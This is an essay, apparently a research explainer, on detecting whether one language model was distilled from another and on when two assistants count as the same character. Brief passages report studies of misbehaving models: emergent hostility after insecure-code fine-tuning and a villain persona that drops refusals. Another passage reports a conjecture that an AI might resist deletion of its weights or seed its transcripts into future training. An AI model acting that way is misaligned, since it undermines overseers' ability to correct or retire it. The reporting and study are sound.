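They first give each candidate the same public prompts, such as mathematics problems, and collect its answers. They then have the suspect and the reference compute how probable they find each answer, token by token. The loss ℓ is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so a lower loss means that the model predicts the text better. The score of a candidate's answer y to a prompt x is

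score = ℓ_reference(x, y) − ℓ_suspect(x, y)

The candidate with the highest average score is the likeliest teacher. (They also try a second rule, which counts how often each candidate comes first when the scores are sorted.) An invented example shows why the subtraction matters:

| Candidate | Loss of the reference | Loss of the suspect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Y | 1.40 | 1.10 | 0.30 |

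Both the suspect and the reference predict X's answers better than Y's, probably because X writes predictable text. But the suspect improves on the reference much more for Y's answers than for X's. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.30 means the suspect gives Y's tokens probabilities about 35 percent higher, on average, than the reference does.

To test the method, Rawat and colleagues trained four small models on answers from three teachers, using two sets of prompts. Of the resulting 24 students, they kept the 19 that had become better at mathematics. The method had to choose between the three teachers and a fourth model, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. These are the percentages of students whose teacher each method identified:

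| True teacher | Cosine similarity of answers | Loss of the suspect alone | Loss compared with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 28.6 | 100 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.7 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Comparing with the reference correctly identified the teacher for all 19 students. For one student tracked through training, it identified the teacher after only 32 examples. It also worked with programming prompts, although the students had trained on mathematics.

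These conditions were favourable because the reference was the exact model from which training had started. For one Llama student, an earlier Llama model that followed instructions worked equally well as a reference, but using base models as references gave the wrong answer whenever GPT-OSS was the teacher. The method also did worse when the teacher had written its answers under unusual instructions, identifying the teachers of only two of four students, or three of four when the candidates were first given examples of the student's style.

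Rawat and colleagues also tested the method on seven published models openly trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Choosing from ten possible source models, it correctly identified R1 for all seven. But given only R1's final answers, without the reasoning that precedes them, it identified R1 for none. This seriously limits the method's use in the disputes about Claude and ChatGPT, because Anthropic and OpenAI usually show users only a summary of the reasoning.

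### Deciding whether there was a teacher at all

Like a closed-set classifier, the method always ranks some candidate first, even if none of them is the teacher. Rawat and colleagues therefore accept the top candidate as the teacher only if its lead over the runner-up exceeds a threshold. They included the true teacher among the candidates in half of their tests, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

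The decision was right 82.9 percent of the time when the threshold was set using other students of the same teachers, but only 60.5 percent of the time when there were no other students of the teacher in question. The size of the lead seems to depend mainly on the teacher. GPT-OSS and Qwen3, which write out long reasoning, left strong traces in all their students, but the test detected Llama's influence in only one of its seven students. An investigator who suspects that a model learned from Claude should therefore first train some students on Claude's outputs to find out how large a lead to expect.

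### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues applied the method to three models whose training data is not public. The clearest result is for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which they compared with its preview version. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first by a wide margin on both sets of prompts. R1 was released in January 2025, between the preview in November 2024 and the final QwQ-32B in March 2025. Alibaba may therefore have used R1's outputs in developing the final version, although it could also have used text from another model that had learned from R1.

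OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top for DeepSeek-R1. The reference was a much older and smaller DeepSeek model, so the score reflects everything that changed between that model and R1, including the general shift towards long reasoning.

GPT-OSS has no suitable earlier version to use as a reference. With GPT-2 XL in that role, DeepSeek-R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest as its possible sources. But all three models could resemble one another because they learned from o1 rather than from each other, so the ranking doesn't show that OpenAI copied DeepSeek. Even then, o1 could rank low because it hides its reasoning. Rawat and colleagues call the conclusion about GPT-OSS highly uncertain.

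They also looked for a habit particular to o1, its unusually frequent use of special characters such as "•". They wrote each of o1's answers once with these characters and once with plain-text codes in their place, then measured how much more the suspect had improved over its reference on the first version than on the second. This gap was 0.057 to 0.073 in four students that they had trained on o1's outputs. In most models that probably had not learned from o1, it was close to zero or negative, but it reached 0.037 in Gemma 3 12B.

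The gap for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.937, more than twelve times as large as for any of the known students. Its size may not be strong evidence, because the measure may be unreliable with an old reference model. For GPT-OSS 120B, the gap was 0.83 with GPT-2 XL as the reference and 0.32 with the smaller GPT-OSS 20B. A newer model may be better at handling special characters regardless of which model taught it.

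The method therefore works best on a model that learned from one teacher in its last stage of training, gives access to its probabilities, and has a recent earlier version free of the suspected influence. Open models can give access to their probabilities, but few of today's assistants are likely to meet all three conditions. Rawat and colleagues don't know which model their method would identify if a second model had rewritten the teacher's answers before training.

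### Training models to serve as a baseline

An investigator can also create a null baseline by training models with and without the teacher's outputs. In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) call these shadow models. They trained 50 copies of Llama 3.2 3B on a Qwen teacher's written reasoning and another 50 on reference answers to the same kinds of questions. Each copy was trained on a random half of 500 questions.

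For every question, they measured how well each shadow model predicted the teacher's reasoning, and fitted one normal curve to the distilled shadows and another to the independent ones. If a suspect's result for question i is gᵢ, that question contributes

λᵢ = log [ p(gᵢ | distilled) / p(gᵢ | independent) ]

to the suspect's total. This is the likelihood ratio again, in logarithmic form. A single question hardly separated the two groups, with an AUC of 0.67, but the total over all 500 separated them completely.

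Adding up logarithms is the same as multiplying factors, so this may look like the mistake of treating correlated traits as independent. Chen and Du avoid it because they don't take the total at face value. They compare it with the totals of the independent shadows, which answered the same questions and have the same kinds of correlations:

p = (1 + number of independent shadows that score at least as high) / (1 + number of independent shadows)

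If 50 independent shadows all score lower than the suspect, p is 1/51, or about 0.02. A test that catches every distilled model and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others multiplies the odds of distillation by 50, as does a trait with a rate of 2 percent. That raises a probability of 1 percent to 34 percent, so a p of 0.02 doesn't mean the suspect is 98 percent likely to be distilled. The true rate of false alarms may be much lower, but showing that the test multiplies the odds by 1,000 would take about 1,000 independent shadows.

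Paraphrasing the teacher's reasoning before training weakened the signal, more so when another model wrote the paraphrase, but the test still flagged all of these suspects at a threshold of 0.05. To run the test, the investigator needs to know some of the questions used in training and has to train the shadows in the same way as the suspect, which would be very expensive for a leading assistant. The independent shadows learned from reference answers, not from another model's reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test can distinguish a student of this teacher from a student of a similar one.

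A developer worried about copying could plant a rare trait, called a watermark, in its model's outputs. The watermark can be a statistical pattern in word choice, picked at random so that an unrelated model would almost never show it. This makes convergence an unlikely explanation for a match, but a student model might still pick up the pattern from transcripts on the web. Rawat and colleagues cite work showing that later training can often weaken or remove watermarks.

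### What access records add

Tests of behavior can't show how a developer obtained another model's outputs. The company that runs the suspected teacher can look at who used it. Anthropic did this for its February 2026 accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which it says used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Laboratory | Exchanges | How Anthropic says it identified the laboratory |
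|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against a list of criteria. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

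If these records are accurate, they show who collected whose outputs and when, which similarity alone can't. Neither a common ancestor nor shared web text could explain the records. However, they don't show that the laboratories used the outputs to train a particular model, or that any given trait came from the outputs. For example, Claude's grades might influence a student model much as a shared judge would, without giving it Claude's phrasing. The number of exchanges doesn't establish how much influence they had, because a small set of examples can have a large effect if it comes last in training and little effect if it is mixed into far more data.

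Outsiders can't check the records because Anthropic published only its conclusions. Anthropic also competes with the three companies it accused, and it used the same statement to argue for restrictions on chip exports. None of the three had responded publicly by the time TechInformed reported on the accusations.

In July, the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that there was no evidence for such claims about Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Anthropic published more details in September, but they don't clearly support the claim about Fable. Anthropic said the requests Moonshot forwarded went mostly to Claude's Opus models, and it named Zhipu as the company that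 tried to distill Fable.

Anthropic's September accusations are much larger. It attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July 2026, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours (林, 2026, *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*). A day before Anthropic's report, China's commerce ministry had rejected similar accusations by US agencies as groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

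The new details make it harder to trace a trait to its source. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so a laboratory could train on Claude's outputs without appearing in Anthropic's records. It also says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Many developers use Qwen models to generate training data, so some of Claude's traits could reach assistants whose developers never used Claude. Ruberry reported that OpenAI has also accused Moonshot, so Kimi may have had at least two teachers, which would violate the main assumption of Rawat and colleagues' method.

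Records and behavior sometimes implicate the same companies. Desai and colleagues found that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 write unusually like Claude, and Anthropic accused the developers of both in its September report. This agreement is limited evidence because the report accuses seven Chinese laboratories, including most of the best known. Still, the two kinds of evidence can strengthen each other. Suppose someone judges from the records that B is 50 percent likely to have learned from A. A shared trait that multiplies the odds by 50 would then raise the probability to 98 percent. Without the records, starting from 1 percent, the same trait would raise it only to 34 percent.

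## How much resemblance would make two assistants the same character?

Even if access records showed exactly which habits Kimi had picked up from Claude, we would still need to define "character" before we could say whether Kimi had become the same character as Claude or had only acquired some of Claude's manners.

### Catchphrases, stereotypes and character

Readers who call a text "so Claude" may be responding to different things. As Loi points out, some notice only catchphrases such as "load-bearing". Others compare the text with a public stereotype of Claude, the habits people expect a parody to include. Readers may also recognize a character in a fuller sense, a set of connected tendencies that appear in many kinds of task and remain when the familiar phrases are gone. An assistant with Claude's character would look for the point an argument depends on and draw attention to it, whether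 or not it used the word "load-bearing".

A character, in this sense, lets people predict how an assistant will behave in new cases. Knowing only Claude's catchphrases lets someone predict that it will use them again, while knowing its character should also let them predict how it will handle an unfamiliar kind of request, such as a plea to praise a weak poem. Loi insists on this condition because "character" would otherwise be just another name for a pattern people had already noticed.

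Loi proposes a blinded test of whether people can recognize such a character. Raters would read answers to unfamiliar tasks, with the brand name and well-known phrases removed, and grade how Claude-like each answer was. The researchers would have to state which version of Claude they sampled. The result would support a real character if the raters agreed more than a suitable baseline would predict, and if their judgments carried over to new tasks, prompts and answer lengths. Loi does not run the test and accepts that it might reveal only a stereotype. Raters could also agree because they all responded to something simple, such as length, so the test would need answers of similar length from other assistants.

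If the raters passed, Loi would next look for a pattern in Claude's internal activations that predicted their ratings better than vocabulary, length or sentiment did. Researchers could then strengthen or weaken the pattern. If this changed what Claude treated as important and how it handled disagreement, they would have found part of what produces its character. If the change only added warm phrases, and disappeared in technical or concise answers, they would have found a style. Outsiders can't run this experiment on Claude because they can't access its activations. They could run it on an open model that imitates Claude, but that would only show how the imitation works.

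Even a successful test would not show which thing has the character. Loi notes that a new conversation with Claude can feel familiar at once although it inherits nothing from the previous one, and that a single conversation can continue while the character in it changes. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) illustrates the general distinction with billiard balls. Two white balls may be exactly alike (qualitatively identical) without being the same ball (numerically identical), and a white ball painted red is still the same ball. Saying that two assistants have the same character means that they are alike in certain ways, as the two white balls are.

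### Five possible thresholds

Requiring that no classifier be able to tell two assistants apart would be too strict, because classifiers can also separate releases of one assistant. *One Sequence Is Enough* asked 51 models, including several versions from the same families, to write 294 integers between 1 and 355 on instinct. A classifier identified the right model from one such list 92.7 percent of the time. Sun and colleagues could tell some pairs of models within Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family apart from their ordinary answers, with up to 85.5 percent accuracy. Under this threshold, almost any update would produce a different character, even if it changed only how the model picked integers.

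We could instead require that two assistants differ no more than one of them differs from itself. This allows for ordinary variation, but how much it allows depends on what we hold fixed. In Vasilyev's month of scores for presidents' actions, Claude Opus 5 at one effort setting passes as the same character as Claude Opus 5 at another, as it should. But Mistral's chatbot changed so much during that month that if we allowed that much difference, most pairs of different assistants would pass too.

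A third option is to require that two assistants be as close as two models that share a name. Yang and colleagues compared both Kimi-K2 (thinking) and Claude Opus 4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kimi-K2's tool habits were practically as close to Sonnet's as Opus's were. On separate scales from 1 to 5, the judge rated Kimi-K2's writing slightly less close to Sonnet's than Opus's was in wording (3.86 against 4.02), structure (3.57 against 3.80) and how its reasoning led to its actions (3.51 against 3.72). Whether Kimi-K2 passes depends on which measure we use and on whether a gap of about 0.2 matters.

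A shared name is also a doubtful standard, because a developer can keep a name while changing the character. When OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o, many users objected to losing a model they found warmer or more familiar, and OpenAI restored access. Loi cites Lai's study of 1,482 public posts about the backlash, which found that some users depended on GPT-4o as a tool and others were attached to it as a companion. Loi doesn't consider the episode decisive, but it suggests that some users didn't find a newer model from the same company close enough to GPT-4o.

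Perhaps experienced users should decide whether two assistants are the same character. Without results from Loi's test, the nearest evidence comes from language models acting as judges. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) found that models named another model's family fairly accurately but its exact version only 0 to 26 percent of the time. This fits the everyday idea that a character can stay the same across releases. However, the models recognized their own family much better than others, so the result may depend on the judge. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 come close to meeting this standard in their writing, since the best judges in the study by Desai and colleagues mistook most of their texts for Claude's. But judges who know an assistant only by its stereotype would also accept a good parody of it.

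The last threshold requires two assistants to match on the traits that shape much of their other behavior. How an assistant weighs honesty against kindness affects how it reviews a poem, delivers bad medical news and admits its own mistakes, while its use of bold type affects very little else. The fine-tuned Qwen model that often called itself Claude but kept its original position on Taiwan could fall short of this threshold if its political positions reflect how it generally handles controversy.

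This comes closest to the ordinary meaning of character, but we need a way to find the organizing traits. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes experiments that suggest one. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, and it began to give hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Later work traced this change to a direction in the model's internal activations that seems to affect its behavior in most contexts. So we could change one trait at a time and see how many others change with it. But the traits researchers have studied this way, such as malice and flattery, are not obviously the ones that distinguish Claude from Gemini.

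Beckmann and Butlin also give a case in which similar manners hide different characters. A helpful assistant playing Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, still refuses harmful requests, but a model that researchers have pushed more deeply into the role does not. A reader might find their ordinary replies equally convincing and see the difference only after a harmful request.

### Similar in what respect?

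All these thresholds assume that we know which similarities count. Goodman (1970), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, argues that calling two things similar means little unless we say in what respect. At an airport, a spectator may group suitcases by shape and colour, the pilot by weight and the passengers by owner. Goodman also imagines three glasses holding water, hydrochloric acid and water with red dye. The first two look most alike, but a thirsty person would group the two glasses of water together.

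Counting shared properties doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that any group of things defines a property, namely that of belonging to the group. In a world with only three things, a, b and c, the things a and b share exactly two properties, belonging to {a, b} and belonging to {a, b, c}. But a and c also share exactly two, and so do b and c. In a world of n things, every pair shares

2ⁿ⁻²

properties, because each of the other n − 2 things can be in the group or not. By this count, Claude Opus 5 is no more like Claude Opus 5.5 than it is like a teapot. We get a more sensible answer only by deciding that some properties matter more than others, and Goodman points out that their importance changes with our purposes. The weights in a trait profile are decisions of this kind, which is why they could determine whether Claude came out closer to GPT or to Gemini.

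*Similarity After Goodman* (2011) argues that Goodman goes too far in concluding that similarity is of little use in philosophy. The paper draws on two psychological theories of similarity. One, by Amos Tversky, compares sets of features, and the other, by Peter Gärdenfors, measures distances in a space of qualities. A researcher who states in advance which traits to compare and how to weight them has done much of what Goodman asks for. Two researchers who choose different traits or weights may then reach different verdicts without contradicting each other.

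Goodman adds that once we say in what respect two things are similar, the word "similar" is redundant. Saying that Claude and Kimi-K2 are similar in looking customers up by email just means that both do it. Likewise, "they have the same character" is shorthand for a list of dispositions the two assistants share, and a reader can't check the claim without the list.

### Chains of near matches

If A is the same character as B, and B the same as C, then A should be the same as C, but close resemblance doesn't always carry over in this way. In another of Goodman's examples, one disc is half red and half blue, a second half blue and half yellow, and a third half yellow and half red. Any two share a colour, but no colour is common to all three. Three assistants could be alike in the same way if A and B shared a writing style, B and C a set of values, and A and C their habits with tools.

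The problem also arises with a single trait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we count two assistants as the same if their rates of asking clarifying questions differ by no more than 5 percentage points. One assistant asks them in 20 percent of conversations, and the rate rises by 4 points with each of its next ten releases. Every release counts as the same as its predecessor, but the last one asks in 60 percent of conversations, three times the original rate. Such a chain can also link assistants from different developers, so a group that includes every linked assistant may contain some that have little in common.

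Parfit faced the same difficulty in asking what makes someone the same person over time. Direct psychological connections include remembering an earlier experience, carrying out an earlier intention and keeping an earlier belief. The number of connections can vary, and Parfit admits that nobody can plausibly say precisely how many are enough. He proposes that there are enough if the number over any day is at least half the number that nearly every actual person has from one day to the next. Parfit calls this strong connectedness.

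Strong connectedness isn't transitive either. Most adults are strongly connected to themselves from each day to the next, but not to themselves twenty years ago. Parfit therefore builds the account of personal identity on overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Such chains suit persons, because someone can remain the same person through great changes, but not characters, since we would ordinarily say that someone who had changed that much had a different character.

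One remedy is to compare every assistant with a fixed reference, such as a particular release of Claude, instead of following a chain. Then the first and last releases in the example would not count as the same. Still, two assistants each within 5 points of the reference could be 10 points apart, so both might be close enough to Claude but not to each other.

Parfit's threshold is also a useful precedent for choosing a cut-off. It is partly factual, since it refers to the connections that people actually have from day to day, but Parfit chose the fraction of one half. Similarly, we could say that two assistants share a character if they have at least half as many distinctive dispositions in common as two successive releases of one assistant usually have. Researchers could measure how many dispositions successive releases share, but they would still have to choose whether to require half of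 that number or, say, two thirds.

### Showing that two assistants are close enough

Once we have chosen a cut-off, we still have to show that two assistants meet it. Finding no statistically significant difference between them does not show that they are the same, because a small study can easily miss a large difference. Suppose A asks a clarifying question in 40 of 100 conversations and B in 50 of 100. The standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the 10-point gap is not significant, but the true gap could well be 20 points.

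An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. As *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains, the researcher chooses a margin ε, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least that large:

|μ_A − μ_B| ≥ ε

Here μ_A and μ_B are the two assistants' true averages. Two one-sided tests check whether the data rule out a difference of ε or more in either direction. At the usual 5 percent level, they do if a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −ε and ε.

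If the margin is 5 points, the interval from 100 conversations per assistant, about −1.5 to 21.5, shows neither a difference nor equivalence. If we instead collect 10,000 conversations from each, and A asks in 40 percent and B in 42, the standard error is about 0.7 points and the interval runs from 0.9 to 3.1. The difference is statistically significant because the interval excludes zero, but the assistants are equivalent for our purposes because the whole interval lies within the margin.

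This combination also occurs in real studies. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, tested whether each model's scores in the two languages were within 10 points of each other. Twelve models passed. A more sensitive test found a real difference for four of them, but it was never larger than 4.8 points.

The researcher has to set the margin before seeing the results, or it is easy to pick one that gives the desired verdict. In the translation study, the margin was 3 points on a 100-point scale, about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes an alternative, which is to report the smallest margin that the data support:

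smallest margin = |observed difference| + 1.64 × standard error

This gives 21.5 points for the small study above and 3.1 for the large one. Readers can then draw their own conclusions, whether their threshold for what matters is 5 points or 2.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) applied equivalence tests to assistants. Forty-seven people rated how faithfully ten assistants' answers to 62 questions matched an expert's reference answers. Eight of the assistants, including ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama, had average deviations between 77.6 and 80.5 percent. All 28 pairs among these eight were equivalent with a margin of 5 points, and 24 pairs were equivalent with a margin of 3 points.

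The stricter test gives a real example of two assistants that are each equivalent to a third but not shown to be equivalent to each other. It did not show that Llama and ChatGPT were equivalent, although at least three of the four assistants that scored between them were equivalent to both. It also did not show that Llama and ChatGPT were more than 3 points apart. The observed gap was 2.8 points, too close to the 3-point margin to rule out a true gap larger than the margin.

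These results are weak evidence about character, because two answers can be equally far from a reference and have nothing else in common. Claude and Gemini had similar overall deviations, at 47.0 and 49.4 percent, but their deviations on individual questions were only weakly correlated (0.12). On questions that needed professional knowledge, Claude's deviation was 45.9 percent and Gemini's was 82.7 percent.

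A test for sameness of character would therefore have to check each important trait separately. This takes a lot of data. If two assistants really are equivalent on twenty independent traits, and each test has a 90 percent chance of showing it, they will pass all twenty tests only 12 percent of the time:

0.9²⁰ = 0.12

Researchers could collect more conversations or accept a few failures, but the number of failures they accept would be yet another cut-off.

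### One character in two companies' models

If two developers' assistants did pass such a test, we could ask whether people who use both are dealing with one AI or two. Beckmann and Butlin discuss what should count as a single mind, if language models have minds at all, and consider three answers the strongest. A mind might be one model as it runs in one conversation. It might be only the part of a conversation in which the model keeps one persona, by which they mean a stable and recognizable profile of beliefs, values and traits. Or it might be whatever produces that persona in a given model, across all its conversations.

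The last two answers depend on personas having boundaries. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that a model's possible activations contain persona regions, which the model tends to settle into and resists leaving. One region would correspond to the helpful assistant, another to the malicious persona that appeared after training on insecure code, and a third to "Aura", a persona that claims to be conscious and sometimes emerges in long conversations. There is partial evidence for such regions. For example, models fine-tuned on bad medical advice and on dangerous sports tips shifted in nearly the same internal direction, as expected if both had moved into the same region.

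Beckmann and Butlin also tested what makes a persona persist. After Qwen 3 32B had drifted into the Aura persona during a conversation, they edited the activations it had stored from its own earlier replies, without changing the text. When asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it. A persona thus seems to persist partly through stored activations, which only the model that produced them can use. Another model that takes over the conversation has to compute its own from the transcript.

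So on all three answers, a character found in both Claude and Kimi would belong to at least two minds. Beckmann and Butlin mention the objection that personas are more like personalities than minds, a view they find coherent but think we don't have to accept. If we do accept it, Claude and Kimi would be like two people with the same temperament. Either way, we can't tell whether the characters are the same by counting minds.

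Persona regions also can't easily serve as a common standard for different models, because each model has its own space of activations. In the role-playing study by Lu and colleagues, the main direction of variation did order the roles in almost the same way in Gemma, Qwen and Llama (correlations above 0.92). But it took 4 dimensions to account for 70 percent of the variation between roles in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama, and the dimensions beyond the main one sometimes had different meanings in different models.

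Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Self*, take a more permissive view. They describe six workable ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity, and argue that several may be coherent at once. In their account, a character need not be tied to any particular set of weights. The six boundaries have different consequences if two developers' models share a character:

| What we count as one AI | If two developers' models share a character |
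|---|---|
| The trained weights | Two AIs |
| All running copies of one model | Two AIs |
| A single conversation | A separate AI in every conversation |
| A model with its prompts, tools and memory | A separate AI in every such system |
| A succession of related models | Two AIs, unless training on another company's outputs counts as descent |
| The character | One AI |

Where an AI draws the boundary of its identity could affect its behavior. Douglas and colleagues suggest that an AI that identifies with its weights might resist their deletion, while one that identifies with its character might try to get its transcripts into the next generation's training data. By that standard, the AI would also continue in a competitor's model that learned the character from those transcripts. But as Loi observes, a model's willingness to adopt one of these boundaries doesn't show that the boundary is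 correct.

### A matter of degree

Parfit imagines a surgeon who can replace someone's memories and character traits with Napoleon's by flipping switches. Flipping one switch changes very little, and flipping all of them produces someone wholly like Napoleon, but it is hard to believe that any single switch determines whether the original person survives. Similarly, a developer could change Claude's dispositions one at a time until they all matched Gemini's, and there would be no step at which one character obviously ended and the other began.

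Parfit (1982) argues that identity could be all-or-nothing only if it consisted of something more than the various psychological continuities, though many people feel that his case must have a definite answer, even if nobody can find it. Whatever we think about persons, his argument is convincing for characters, because a character just is an organized pattern of dispositions. Once we know which dispositions two assistants share, how strongly each has them and how they fit together, there is no further fact about whether the two are the same character. We can still draw a line for a particular purpose, as we do when we call a pile of sand a heap.

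Persona regions are the best reason to doubt that the lines between characters are drawn only for convenience. If models do settle into separate regions, some of those lines would be natural. But the best-supported region is the one for helpful assistants in general, and Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini would presumably each be in their own model's version of it. The region's boundary might separate assistants from villains without separating one company's assistant from another's.

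If sameness is a matter of degree, we can try to measure the degree. Loi's idea that a character supports predictions suggests one way to do it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who know Claude well predict its choices in 80 of 100 new dilemmas. The same predictions are right 76 times for a second assistant and 55 times for unrelated ones. The second assistant then has

(76 − 55) / (80 − 55) = 0.84

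of what makes Claude predictable to these people. If the dilemmas were about politics instead, the second assistant might match only 58 predictions, compared with the same 80 and 55, and its share would be 0.12. Someone who wants a familiar writing partner and someone who wants consistent answers about politics could then disagree about whether it is "the same as Claude", and both could be right.
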